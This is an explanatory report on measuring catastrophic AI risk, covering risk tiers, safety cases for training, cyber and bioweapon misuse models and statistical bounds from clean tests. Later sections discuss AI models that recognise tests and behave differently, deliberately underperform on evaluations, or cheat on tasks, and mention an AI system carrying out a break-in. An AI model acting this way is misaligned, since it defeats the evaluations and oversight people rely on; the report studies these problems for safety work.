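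Once a company has fixed two of these three quantities, the third follows. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the model would add a risk of 0.5% without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 80% of the risk. If more training would raise the risk without safeguards to 2%, they must remove at least 95%. A company whose best safeguards remove only 90% has to keep the risk without safeguards at or below 1%, which may mean halting training. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing left to adjust. Estimating figures like the 0.5% is the hard part, and it takes a risk model and expert judgement.

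The company also has to act before the model reaches the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the present safeguards can handle a score of up to 60%, that earlier models gained up to 12 points between tests, and that the test can understate ability by 5 points. The company should then strengthen its safeguards or pause at 43%, because a model that scores 44% today could really be at 61% before the next test. Testing twice as often might halve the allowance for growth and raise the trigger to 49%. If new security takes months to install, the margin has to cover growth during that time as well.

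Such a calculation assumes that the next gain will be no bigger than earlier ones, which nobody can guarantee. It also depends on how hard the testers tried, since weak attempts to draw out an ability make a model look safer than it is. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests that aim to estimate an upper bound on what a model can do. They would repeat the tests whenever training compute has grown by a set proportion, and also after a fixed time, because better tools can improve a model without further training.

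### Sorting models into risk tiers

In a memo that draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, Caputo and colleagues propose several *risk tiers* based on expected harm, rather than a single limit above which a model may not proceed. Each tier has safeguards chosen in advance. The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. They sort harms by likelihood and severity together, so a company could not offset a small chance of disaster against a large chance of a nuisance.

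The company uses the forecast to assign a model a preliminary tier before training. It classifies the model again during training, after the main phase of training, after later tuning, and after release if circumstances change. Staff use a high tier to decide which safeguards to prepare, and once those are working, they test the model again to see whether its tier has dropped. If attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable model may stay in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds, in which case it should not be deployed.

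Numerical tiers suit some dangers better than others. They are promising for cyberattacks, because organisations already record attacks and small ones using AI will probably come before large ones. For loss of control, where possible outcomes vary enormously, the memo uses scenarios instead. The complete scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. Scenarios are less exact than numbers, but they give an auditor something to check, provided the company wrote them before it had the results.

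A small change in an estimate can move a model from one tier to another, a weakness of any system with boundaries. To address this, Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that grow with the possible measurement error and the severity of the tier. In the higher tiers, a company would need stronger evidence to shrink a buffer.

The memo leaves open who should choose the safeguards. A company with a *risk budget* could choose the cheapest combination that brings the model's risk below the limit, and would have a reason to invent better ones. A regulator could instead require certain measures regardless of cost. Requiring measures makes sense for preventing theft of the model's weights, where the benefit is hard to measure and a company might be tempted to economise.

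### Safety cases for training

Somebody still has to show that a model is below its limit. One way to do this is with a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case shifts the burden of proof, because the company must give positive reasons to believe that the danger is low, rather than proceeding because an ordinary round of tests found no danger.

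OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply this idea well before deployment. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

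The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and set blocking thresholds for how often it recognises that it is being tested. They should also attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments where models run), keep tamper-proof records, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

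The rules for approval matter more to a risk team. Several senior people review the safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and IT之家 reports that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders of the run answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews, which gives people who want the run a personal interest in its safety. But the reviewers are all managers, and two may also want the run for their research, so how well the review works depends a lot on how secure the head of safety's job is.

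thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if a company followed them in full, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well. He also wants companies to count an attempted misdeed as an incident even if the safeguards blocked it. This would help the risk team, because blocked attempts are far more common than disasters and show how often only the last safeguard prevented harm.

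A list of good safeguards is not enough to estimate the level of risk. Researchers at Anthropic who sketched safety cases in 2024 hoped that a safety case would support an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the company needs separate arguments for internal use and for release. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

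### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators elsewhere have put numbers on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite these:

| Industry | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power, "unacceptable" above this level | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | per plant-year |
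| British nuclear power, "broadly acceptable" below this level | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 1 million | per plant-year |

The aviation limit looks far stricter partly because it is stated per hour rather than per year. Campos and colleagues convert it to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 plane-years, or about 9 in a million per plane-year, by assuming an aircraft that never lands. The aviation limit also concerns the loss of an aircraft, while the other limit concerns the death of a person.

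Copying either number into an AI policy could mislead. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. In a world of 8 billion people, each person's annual risk of dying in such an attack would be about 1 in 800 million, far below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. If the attack would instead kill everyone, each person's risk would be 100 times the level the regulators call unacceptable. A limit for AI therefore has to specify the size of the event as well as the risk to each person.

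### Who may accept a risk that others bear

A public regulator set the 1 in 10,000 figure for nuclear plants. For AI, Caputo and colleagues write, companies currently decide how much risk everyone else runs. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers first.

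Asking everyone is impossible in practice, and Häggström accepts that medical informed consent does not carry over to projects that affect whole societies. Almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, but without one, some people would bear a risk they had refused. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, but want companies to publish their own limits in the meantime, because a company that sets none still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses.

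OpenAI has asked for national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supports mandatory regulation based on capability. Such rules could require safeguards without the government naming an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which might leave that choice to the companies.

Caputo and colleagues think a model's benefits should count, since refusing to deploy a useful model also has downsides. But they think nobody can yet measure benefits well enough to weigh them against deaths from an attack, so for now they would judge models by their risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, is more willing to weigh benefits against risks. He would not halt AI development for a chance of extinction below 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them.

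Häggström does not want to settle the question by expected value alone, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. His personal judgement is that the present risk is in double-digit percentages, and he thinks developers should have to show that it is small.

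The argument from benefits is also weaker for a single decision than for AI as a whole. If a company delays a model by three months to improve its safeguards, the public loses only three months of benefits. Who pays for the damage also matters. According to thezvi, some expected harm to outsiders during training is acceptable if the company could afford to compensate them and did so, but unlimited damage is a different case. No company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. The risk team should therefore report the risk without subtracting any benefits.

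### How small risks add up

Häggström also objects that a company that accepts a figure like Aaronson's 2% as the limit for one release will apply it again to the next, and so will its rivals. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk of causing extinction, extinction would be more likely than not.

The same happens with much smaller risks. If each decision carries a probability *p* of catastrophe and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* decisions is

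1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, 12 decisions in a year carry a combined risk of about 1.2%. If five developers each make 12 such decisions, the combined risk is about 5.8%.

The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and safeguards and often build one model on another. The effect of this dependence can go in either direction, as these illustrative cases show.

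| How the 60 decisions are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, at 0.1% each | 5.8% |
| One hidden flaw causes a catastrophe at the first decision or never | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance that every decision carries 0.91%, otherwise each carries 0.01% | 4.8% |
| Each decision makes the next one 5% riskier, starting from 0.1% | 30% |

In the second case, surviving the first decision proves that the rest are safe. That would be reassuring only if models stayed the same, because a more capable model can fail in ways that its predecessor could not. In the third case, the average risk per decision is still 0.1%, and a run of safe decisions is some evidence that the true figure is the low one. The last case is the most worrying for AI, because each model may help to build a more dangerous successor.

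Similar methods also lead to similar mistakes. If all five risk teams overlook the same danger and the true risk is 1% per decision, the total risk over 60 decisions is about 45%. An auditor should also check that the estimates cover separate periods. The team can combine estimates this way if each runs only to the next checkpoint. If each covers the following twelve months, the periods overlap and the total counts some dangers twice.

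The same calculation can turn a limit for the industry into a limit for each decision. If a regulator allowed the industry a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and divided it equally among 60 independent decisions, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 6,000. A company that knows only its own 12 decisions cannot tell whether the industry is within the limit. Somebody would have to add up the estimates from all five companies, and those estimates would have to use the same definition of harm and cover the same period. This is part of Caputo and colleagues' case for a common standard.

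## How is a threat turned into a probability?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a risk team estimates a figure such as a 0.1% risk per decision by building a *risk model*, which describes the steps from a hazard to harm and gives each step a probability. Deliberate misuse is the easiest risk to start with, because criminals and terrorists planned attacks long before AI could help them, and their attempts left some evidence. Risk teams need other methods to estimate the risk from a model's own conduct, which has no such history.

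Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method that they developed at SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to study.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those parts for a world without AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how AI at each level of capability would change the estimates.
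6. Combine everything into an overall risk, with its uncertainty.

The aim is to make claims such as "if a model scores above a certain level on this test, we are 90% confident that its expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year." Directors can compare a claim like that with a risk threshold.

### Choosing scenarios and breaking them down

A scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, too many to study in detail. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded military networks, and favoured those with many real cases. They also looked for scenarios in which AI might help attackers by giving them skills they lack, letting them attack more often, or making a new kind of attack possible.

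Each scenario then takes the same form:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

It helps to count attackers and attempts separately because AI might lead new people to try an attack or let the same people try more often.

The chance of success takes the most work to estimate, because an attack usually has several stages. Engineers often lay out these stages as an *event tree*, which starts from the first event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. They can also draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the final harm and works back to everything that had to happen first. Murray and colleagues work backwards in this way and keep splitting until an expert could reasonably estimate each part.

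Splitting the threat further can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges whether a skilled state agency could break into a network draws on knowledge of many past break-ins, including routes the expert would not think to list. If the team asks about each route separately, any route it forgets is left out of the total. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate small parts, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

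### An illustrative attack

Suppose that twenty groups a year each make one attempt at an attack that would kill at least 1,000 people. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A group must obtain what it needs (probability 0.1), then get the technical work right (0.05), and then carry out the attack without being stopped (0.2). Each figure assumes that the group has succeeded so far. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability

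0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

and twenty attempts give 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every 50 years. This is the baseline, the risk in a world without AI.

Real baselines come from historical cases, incident reports and published statistics. Experts in the field then review the baselines. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data. A reviewer of a bioweapons model would have far fewer past attacks to compare it with.

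If AI doubles the chance of getting the technical work right, from 0.05 to 0.10, expected successes also double, to 0.04 a year. If the developer's safeguards remove 80% of this added help, the chance falls to 0.06 and expected successes to 0.024 a year, which is 0.004 above the baseline without the model. An expected number this small is almost the same as the probability of at least one successful attack in a year, which is about 2.37% with the safeguards in place.

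AI could also change how many groups attempt an attack. If easier technical work attracted ten more groups, thirty attempts would give 0.036 expected successes, and the AI model's added risk would be 0.016, four times as high. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

### Asking experts what AI changes

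The doubling in this example was an assumption. To replace it with evidence, a risk team needs to measure something about the AI system. It could run a trial in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or hire experts to try to get harmful help from the system. Such studies are informative but expensive, and each applies to one model that may soon be out of date. Murray and colleagues mostly use *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new model. But solving a benchmark puzzle is only loosely related to succeeding in a real attack.

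Experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but no harder ones. They then estimate the chance that attackers with full use of this system would succeed at a given stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives the team a curve from benchmark performance to probability. The team can then test a new model and read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

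This is a form of *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements. Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses its disagreements, the experts privately revise their estimates, and the organisers combine them. Working alone at first prevents a senior or confident colleague from setting everyone's answer, while the discussion can bring out a fact that only one person knew.

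For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Experts choose that confidence level themselves, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and the threat.

### Combining the estimates

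Murray and colleagues combine the pieces in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which boxes stand for quantities and arrows show which ones influence which. The diagram starts with the benchmark result, which has arrows to the stages of the attack and to the number of attackers. Where attackers must complete every stage, the team multiplies the probabilities, as in the example. Where any one of several routes would be enough, the team subtracts the chance that they all fail from 1. Two independent routes with a 0.1 chance each therefore give a 0.19 chance that at least one succeeds.

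The experts have given ranges, so the answer must be a range too. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's figures aren't mixed with an optimist's.

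A small version can be worked out by hand. If each of the three probabilities in the baseline attack is equally likely to be half or double the value given, independently of the others, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Probabilities that are double their stated value | Expected successes per year | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 1 in 8 |
| One | 0.01 | 3 in 8 |
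| Two | 0.04 | 3 in 8 |
| All three | 0.16 | 1 in 8 |

The average is about 0.039, nearly twice the 0.02 from multiplying the three stated values. Half of this average comes from the worst case, which has only a 1 in 8 chance. A risk team that multiplies everyone's best guesses can therefore understate the expected harm even if no guess is biased. The team should say whether the number it gives the board is an average or a middle value.

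Even in a full simulation, the ranges describe only how unsure the experts are about typical values, such as the average damage per attack. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total harm if a few enormous attacks cause most of it, and they advise modelling these extreme cases separately. This limitation matters a lot for catastrophic risk, which consists of such cases.

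### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The largest published test of the method concerns cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and including data theft, ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. They measured all harm in dollars. They divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' actions sorted into 14 tactics.

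The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers compared a world without useful AI with two others. In one, attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In the other, attackers had a future system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both.

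The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For estimates across all nine scenarios, the team used *simulated experts*. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, five invented professional backgrounds and asked for estimates from each point of view. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

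In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with October 2025 capabilities raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The more capable future system raised it considerably further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success or more damage per attack. A company that tracks only whether its model makes attackers more skilful could miss much of the effect.

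The size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, where the two sets of estimates can be compared, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the human experts' figures produced a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The human estimates were also very lopsided, with an average above the middle half of the simulated results. A minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm, as in the eight-case example.

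Most of the scenarios therefore depend on simulated experts who may be too optimistic. The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence. They also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, although their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. If a developer used its own model in this way, a flaw in the model could also distort the estimate of the model's risk.

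The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. An auditor could find errors like these in an afternoon without knowing much about hacking.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures compare a world without AI to one in which all the attackers in a scenario have unrestricted access to it. At a checkpoint, a developer instead needs to know how much risk its own model would add, with safeguards, when attackers already have other models.

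### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biological attacks are rarer than cyberattacks, so there is less history to build on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that asked people to estimate the risk directly. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of capability, or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

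| What the experts were told to assume | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

So the median expert thought that AI could make such an epidemic about five times as likely, and that precautions could remove roughly nine-tenths of the increase. A developer cannot credit its own safeguards with all of this reduction. The precautions included protections against users who try to get round a model's refusals, a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private, and a law making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. A developer can protect its own model, but it cannot control what its rivals publish or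 whether the law passes.

One of the conditions had already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the forecast does not isolate the effect of one test result. Experts who imagined a future with such a system may also have imagined other changes that would come with it, such as better laboratory tools.

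*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a step-by-step model of a narrower threat, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. The model has six quantities: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

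He put the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI help he was studying, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helped with planning, his estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They were commenting on his analysis, so their agreement is not fully independent.

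The ranges are very wide. The top of Righetti's range with AI help is about 85 times the bottom, while AI help raises the central estimate only about sevenfold. The direction of the change is easier to support than either estimate, because much of the uncertainty, such as how often an attack would become an epidemic, affects both. A limit on added risk is still hard to apply when the estimate might be nearly ten times too high or too low.

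### Updating the estimate at the next checkpoint

A risk team has to revise its estimate when new evidence arrives, as forecasters did with one laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

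Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median prediction was 27% with AI and 12% without. The median forecaster also gave a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, though the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 who later learned the results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

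That change is modest given the surprise, but there are good reasons for it. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The trial was also too small to rule out some benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pooled the results of several tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Later models may also help more. The forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

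The illustrative attack can show the arithmetic of an update. At the next checkpoint, the developer has trained the model further. Before testing it, the risk team gives an 80% chance that the model still doubles attackers' chance of getting the technical work right, to 0.10, and a 20% chance that the model now quadruples that chance, to 0.20. The team then runs a harder test. It expects the model to pass 80% of the time if it quadruples attackers' chance, and 20% of the time if it only doubles it.

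The model passes. Passing is four times as likely if the model gives the greater help, so the odds of the greater help rise from 1:4 to 1:1. The team's new average for the technical work is therefore 0.15, halfway between 0.10 and 0.20.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of getting the technical work right | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.05 | 0.020 | none |
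| First checkpoint, no safeguards | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| First checkpoint, with safeguards | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Next checkpoint, no safeguards | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Next checkpoint, with safeguards | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

If the board had set a limit of 0.005 added successes a year, the model would have met it at the first checkpoint and would now exceed it. To meet the limit again, the safeguards would have to remove 87.5% of the added help instead of 80%. The team should also retest the safeguards. If someone has found a way around them and they now remove only half of the added help, expected successes rise to 0.040.

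The update depends heavily on the team's estimates of how likely each kind of model is to pass, so the team should write these estimates down before it runs the test, as it does with its criteria for acceptable risk.

### When one cause affects several steps

Multiplying probabilities is only safe if each one already takes account of the earlier steps. Imagine an attack with just two steps, each with an average success probability of 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.01. But suppose that half of the groups are skilled, with a 0.19 chance at each step, and half are unskilled, with a 0.01 chance at each. The average at each step is still 0.1, yet the chance of completing both is

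½ × 0.19² + ½ × 0.01² = 0.0181

which is 81% higher. Of the groups that get through the first step, 95% are skilled, so the survivors have a 0.181 chance at the next one, well above the average of 0.1.

The gap widens as the number of steps in the attack grows. With three steps that depend on skill in the same way, the true probability is 3.4 times the product of the averages, and with five steps it is 12 times. A developer could therefore split an attack into many steps, find each one fairly unlikely, and report a reassuringly small probability that is only a tenth of the true one.

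The arithmetic is the same if all the groups are equally skilled but the team does not know how much the AI system helps. A system that turns out to be good at one technical task is probably good at others too. Dependence can also reduce the risk. An early break-in might alert the defenders and make the next stage harder. If attackers need only one of two routes to work, the shared probability in the example lowers their chance of success from 0.19 to about 0.182.

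Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such links. Murray and colleagues deal with them partly by asking experts for the chance of each step given success in the previous one. In the two-step example, the correct answer for the second step is 0.181, which gives the right product. Many people would probably say 0.1, because they would picture an average group. A safer approach is to add a box for attackers' skill to the Bayesian network, with arrows to every step it affects, and estimate the skilled and unskilled groups separately.

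Some causes affect every scenario. Weak testing, or a system that deliberately performs badly on tests, makes every estimate based on the benchmark scores too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this to matter more than any other single quantity in a full model. The team should therefore enter it once, as a shared cause, instead of treating it as a small separate uncertainty in each scenario.

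### Scenarios nobody listed

A risk model contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Engineers can allow for the rest with a *leak term*, an extra probability that harm occurs by some route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero to simplify the calculations, but accept that they did not include every route. They also say their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack. Some experts suggested stranger ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars, but the researchers thought novel scenarios were probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

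That was in December 2025, seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The attacker in that incident was an AI system, which is not the case in any of the nine cyber scenarios. The incident does not refute the researchers' figures, because they were modelling misuse by people, but it shows how soon an unlisted kind of attacker can appear.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find catastrophic scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is about as bad as things can get, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues want organisations to keep writing new scenarios so that they can consider more of the possible disasters before any happen.

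The effect on an estimate is easy to see if expected harm is a sum:

expected loss per year = (rate × average loss) for one kind of event + the same for the next kind, and so on

The estimate leaves out any event that nobody has imagined, even though that event adds to the true total. Adding a new scenario can include some of what is missing, provided that it does not overlap with one already on the list.

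In one procedure, an organisation writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and when someone could have prevented it. A separate group with experience in insurance estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The organisation then publishes the account with a revised estimate of the overall risk, and the process repeats. This has a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where a government programme makes insurers estimate their losses from an invented attack. One scenario described a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner and the wind direction.

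Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model of this process that the scenario writers and the estimators should remain independent. The practical reasons resemble those for separating a risk team from developers. People who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. Vivid detail also makes a story more convincing, although each added detail makes the exact sequence of events less probable. If the estimators chose the scenarios, they might avoid those they didn't know how to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues think that separation can also reduce excessive alarm, because someone other than the writer has to give each frightening story a realistic probability.

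The insurance precedent supports only part of the proposal, because insurers estimate the damage from an invented attack but do not have to estimate its probability, which is harder. The chance of a bomb at a particular street corner on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, and adding up a few dozen such scenarios would still give a total close to zero. The estimators therefore have to decide what wider class of attacks each scenario represents and then estimate the probability of the whole class. Two careful groups could define these classes differently and reach very different totals.

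Carpenter and colleagues accept that writing more scenarios will not reveal how much remains unimagined. A risk team could still track how much each new batch of scenarios adds to its estimate. If the latest batch adds as much as the first, the list is probably far from complete, and a leak term of zero would be hard to defend.

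## How can the risk from the model's own behaviour be estimated?

Unlike misuse, harm from a model's own behaviour has few precedents. None of them, including the Hugging Face break-in, was a catastrophe. Risk teams can partly make up for the lack of precedents by running a model thousands of times in experiments. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its copies also share the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail may make them all fail.

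Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. The average is one failure a day, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If they all respond to one shared trigger, then on average no copy fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Safeguards designed to contain one faulty copy at a time could cope with independent failures but perhaps not with 1,000 failures at once.

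### What clean tests can show

Suppose testers run a model *N* times and see no failures. If the true chance of failure per run is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials.

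The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, not a best guess, and the true rate may be zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that *N* random samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/*N*, because the sample nearly always contains no failures, whether the true figure is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

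The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The trials are independent of each other.
- The test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in real use.
- The testers notice every failure.
- The model does not change after the tests, and behaves the same way in tests as in use.

All of these can fail for AI models. Testers often run the same prompt many times, and the chance of failure can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had roughly a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. So 10,000 trials made up of 100 prompts run 100 times each may be little more informative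 than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3%.

Real users also try things that testers did not, and some deliberately search for failures. Companies also give models new tools after testing. If testers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*N*. The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### When the model recognises a test

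A model might cause serious harm in real use but usually behave well in tests because it recognises them. Sometimes it would mistake a test for real use and misbehave. Before testing, the risk team gives a 5% chance that its model is like this and a 95% chance that it is harmless and will pass every trial. The table shows how much 10,000 clean trials should change these probabilities. All figures are illustrative.

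| Chance that a harmful model misbehaves in one trial | Probability that the model is harmful, after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.5% |
| Never | 5% |

How strongly a clean test record supports safety depends on how often a harmful model would slip up, which cannot be determined from the record itself. The same record is overwhelming evidence of safety in the first row and no evidence in the last.

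People disagree about how well current models recognise tests. LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026) includes a November post by someone who builds alignment tests full time. The writer thinks that frontier models are not very aware of being tested, and that people sometimes mistake other odd behaviour for test recognition. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is a good reason to measure recognition instead of assuming it.

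A risk team can allow for the chance that the model recognised a test by setting aside the trials in which it showed signs of suspecting one. If the model showed such signs in 9,000 of 10,000 clean trials, the team could base its bound on the other 1,000, which would raise the bound from 0.03% to 0.3%. Even this may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without showing any sign of it. Records of real use help, though a model may suspect a test there too.

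### Making rare failures common

Testers can get more from each trial with *importance sampling*. They change the conditions so that failures become common, count them, and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues did this by altering a model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers. They then gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance of this answer from the real model ÷ chance of this answer from the altered model

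A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the real model counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the real model's failure rate.

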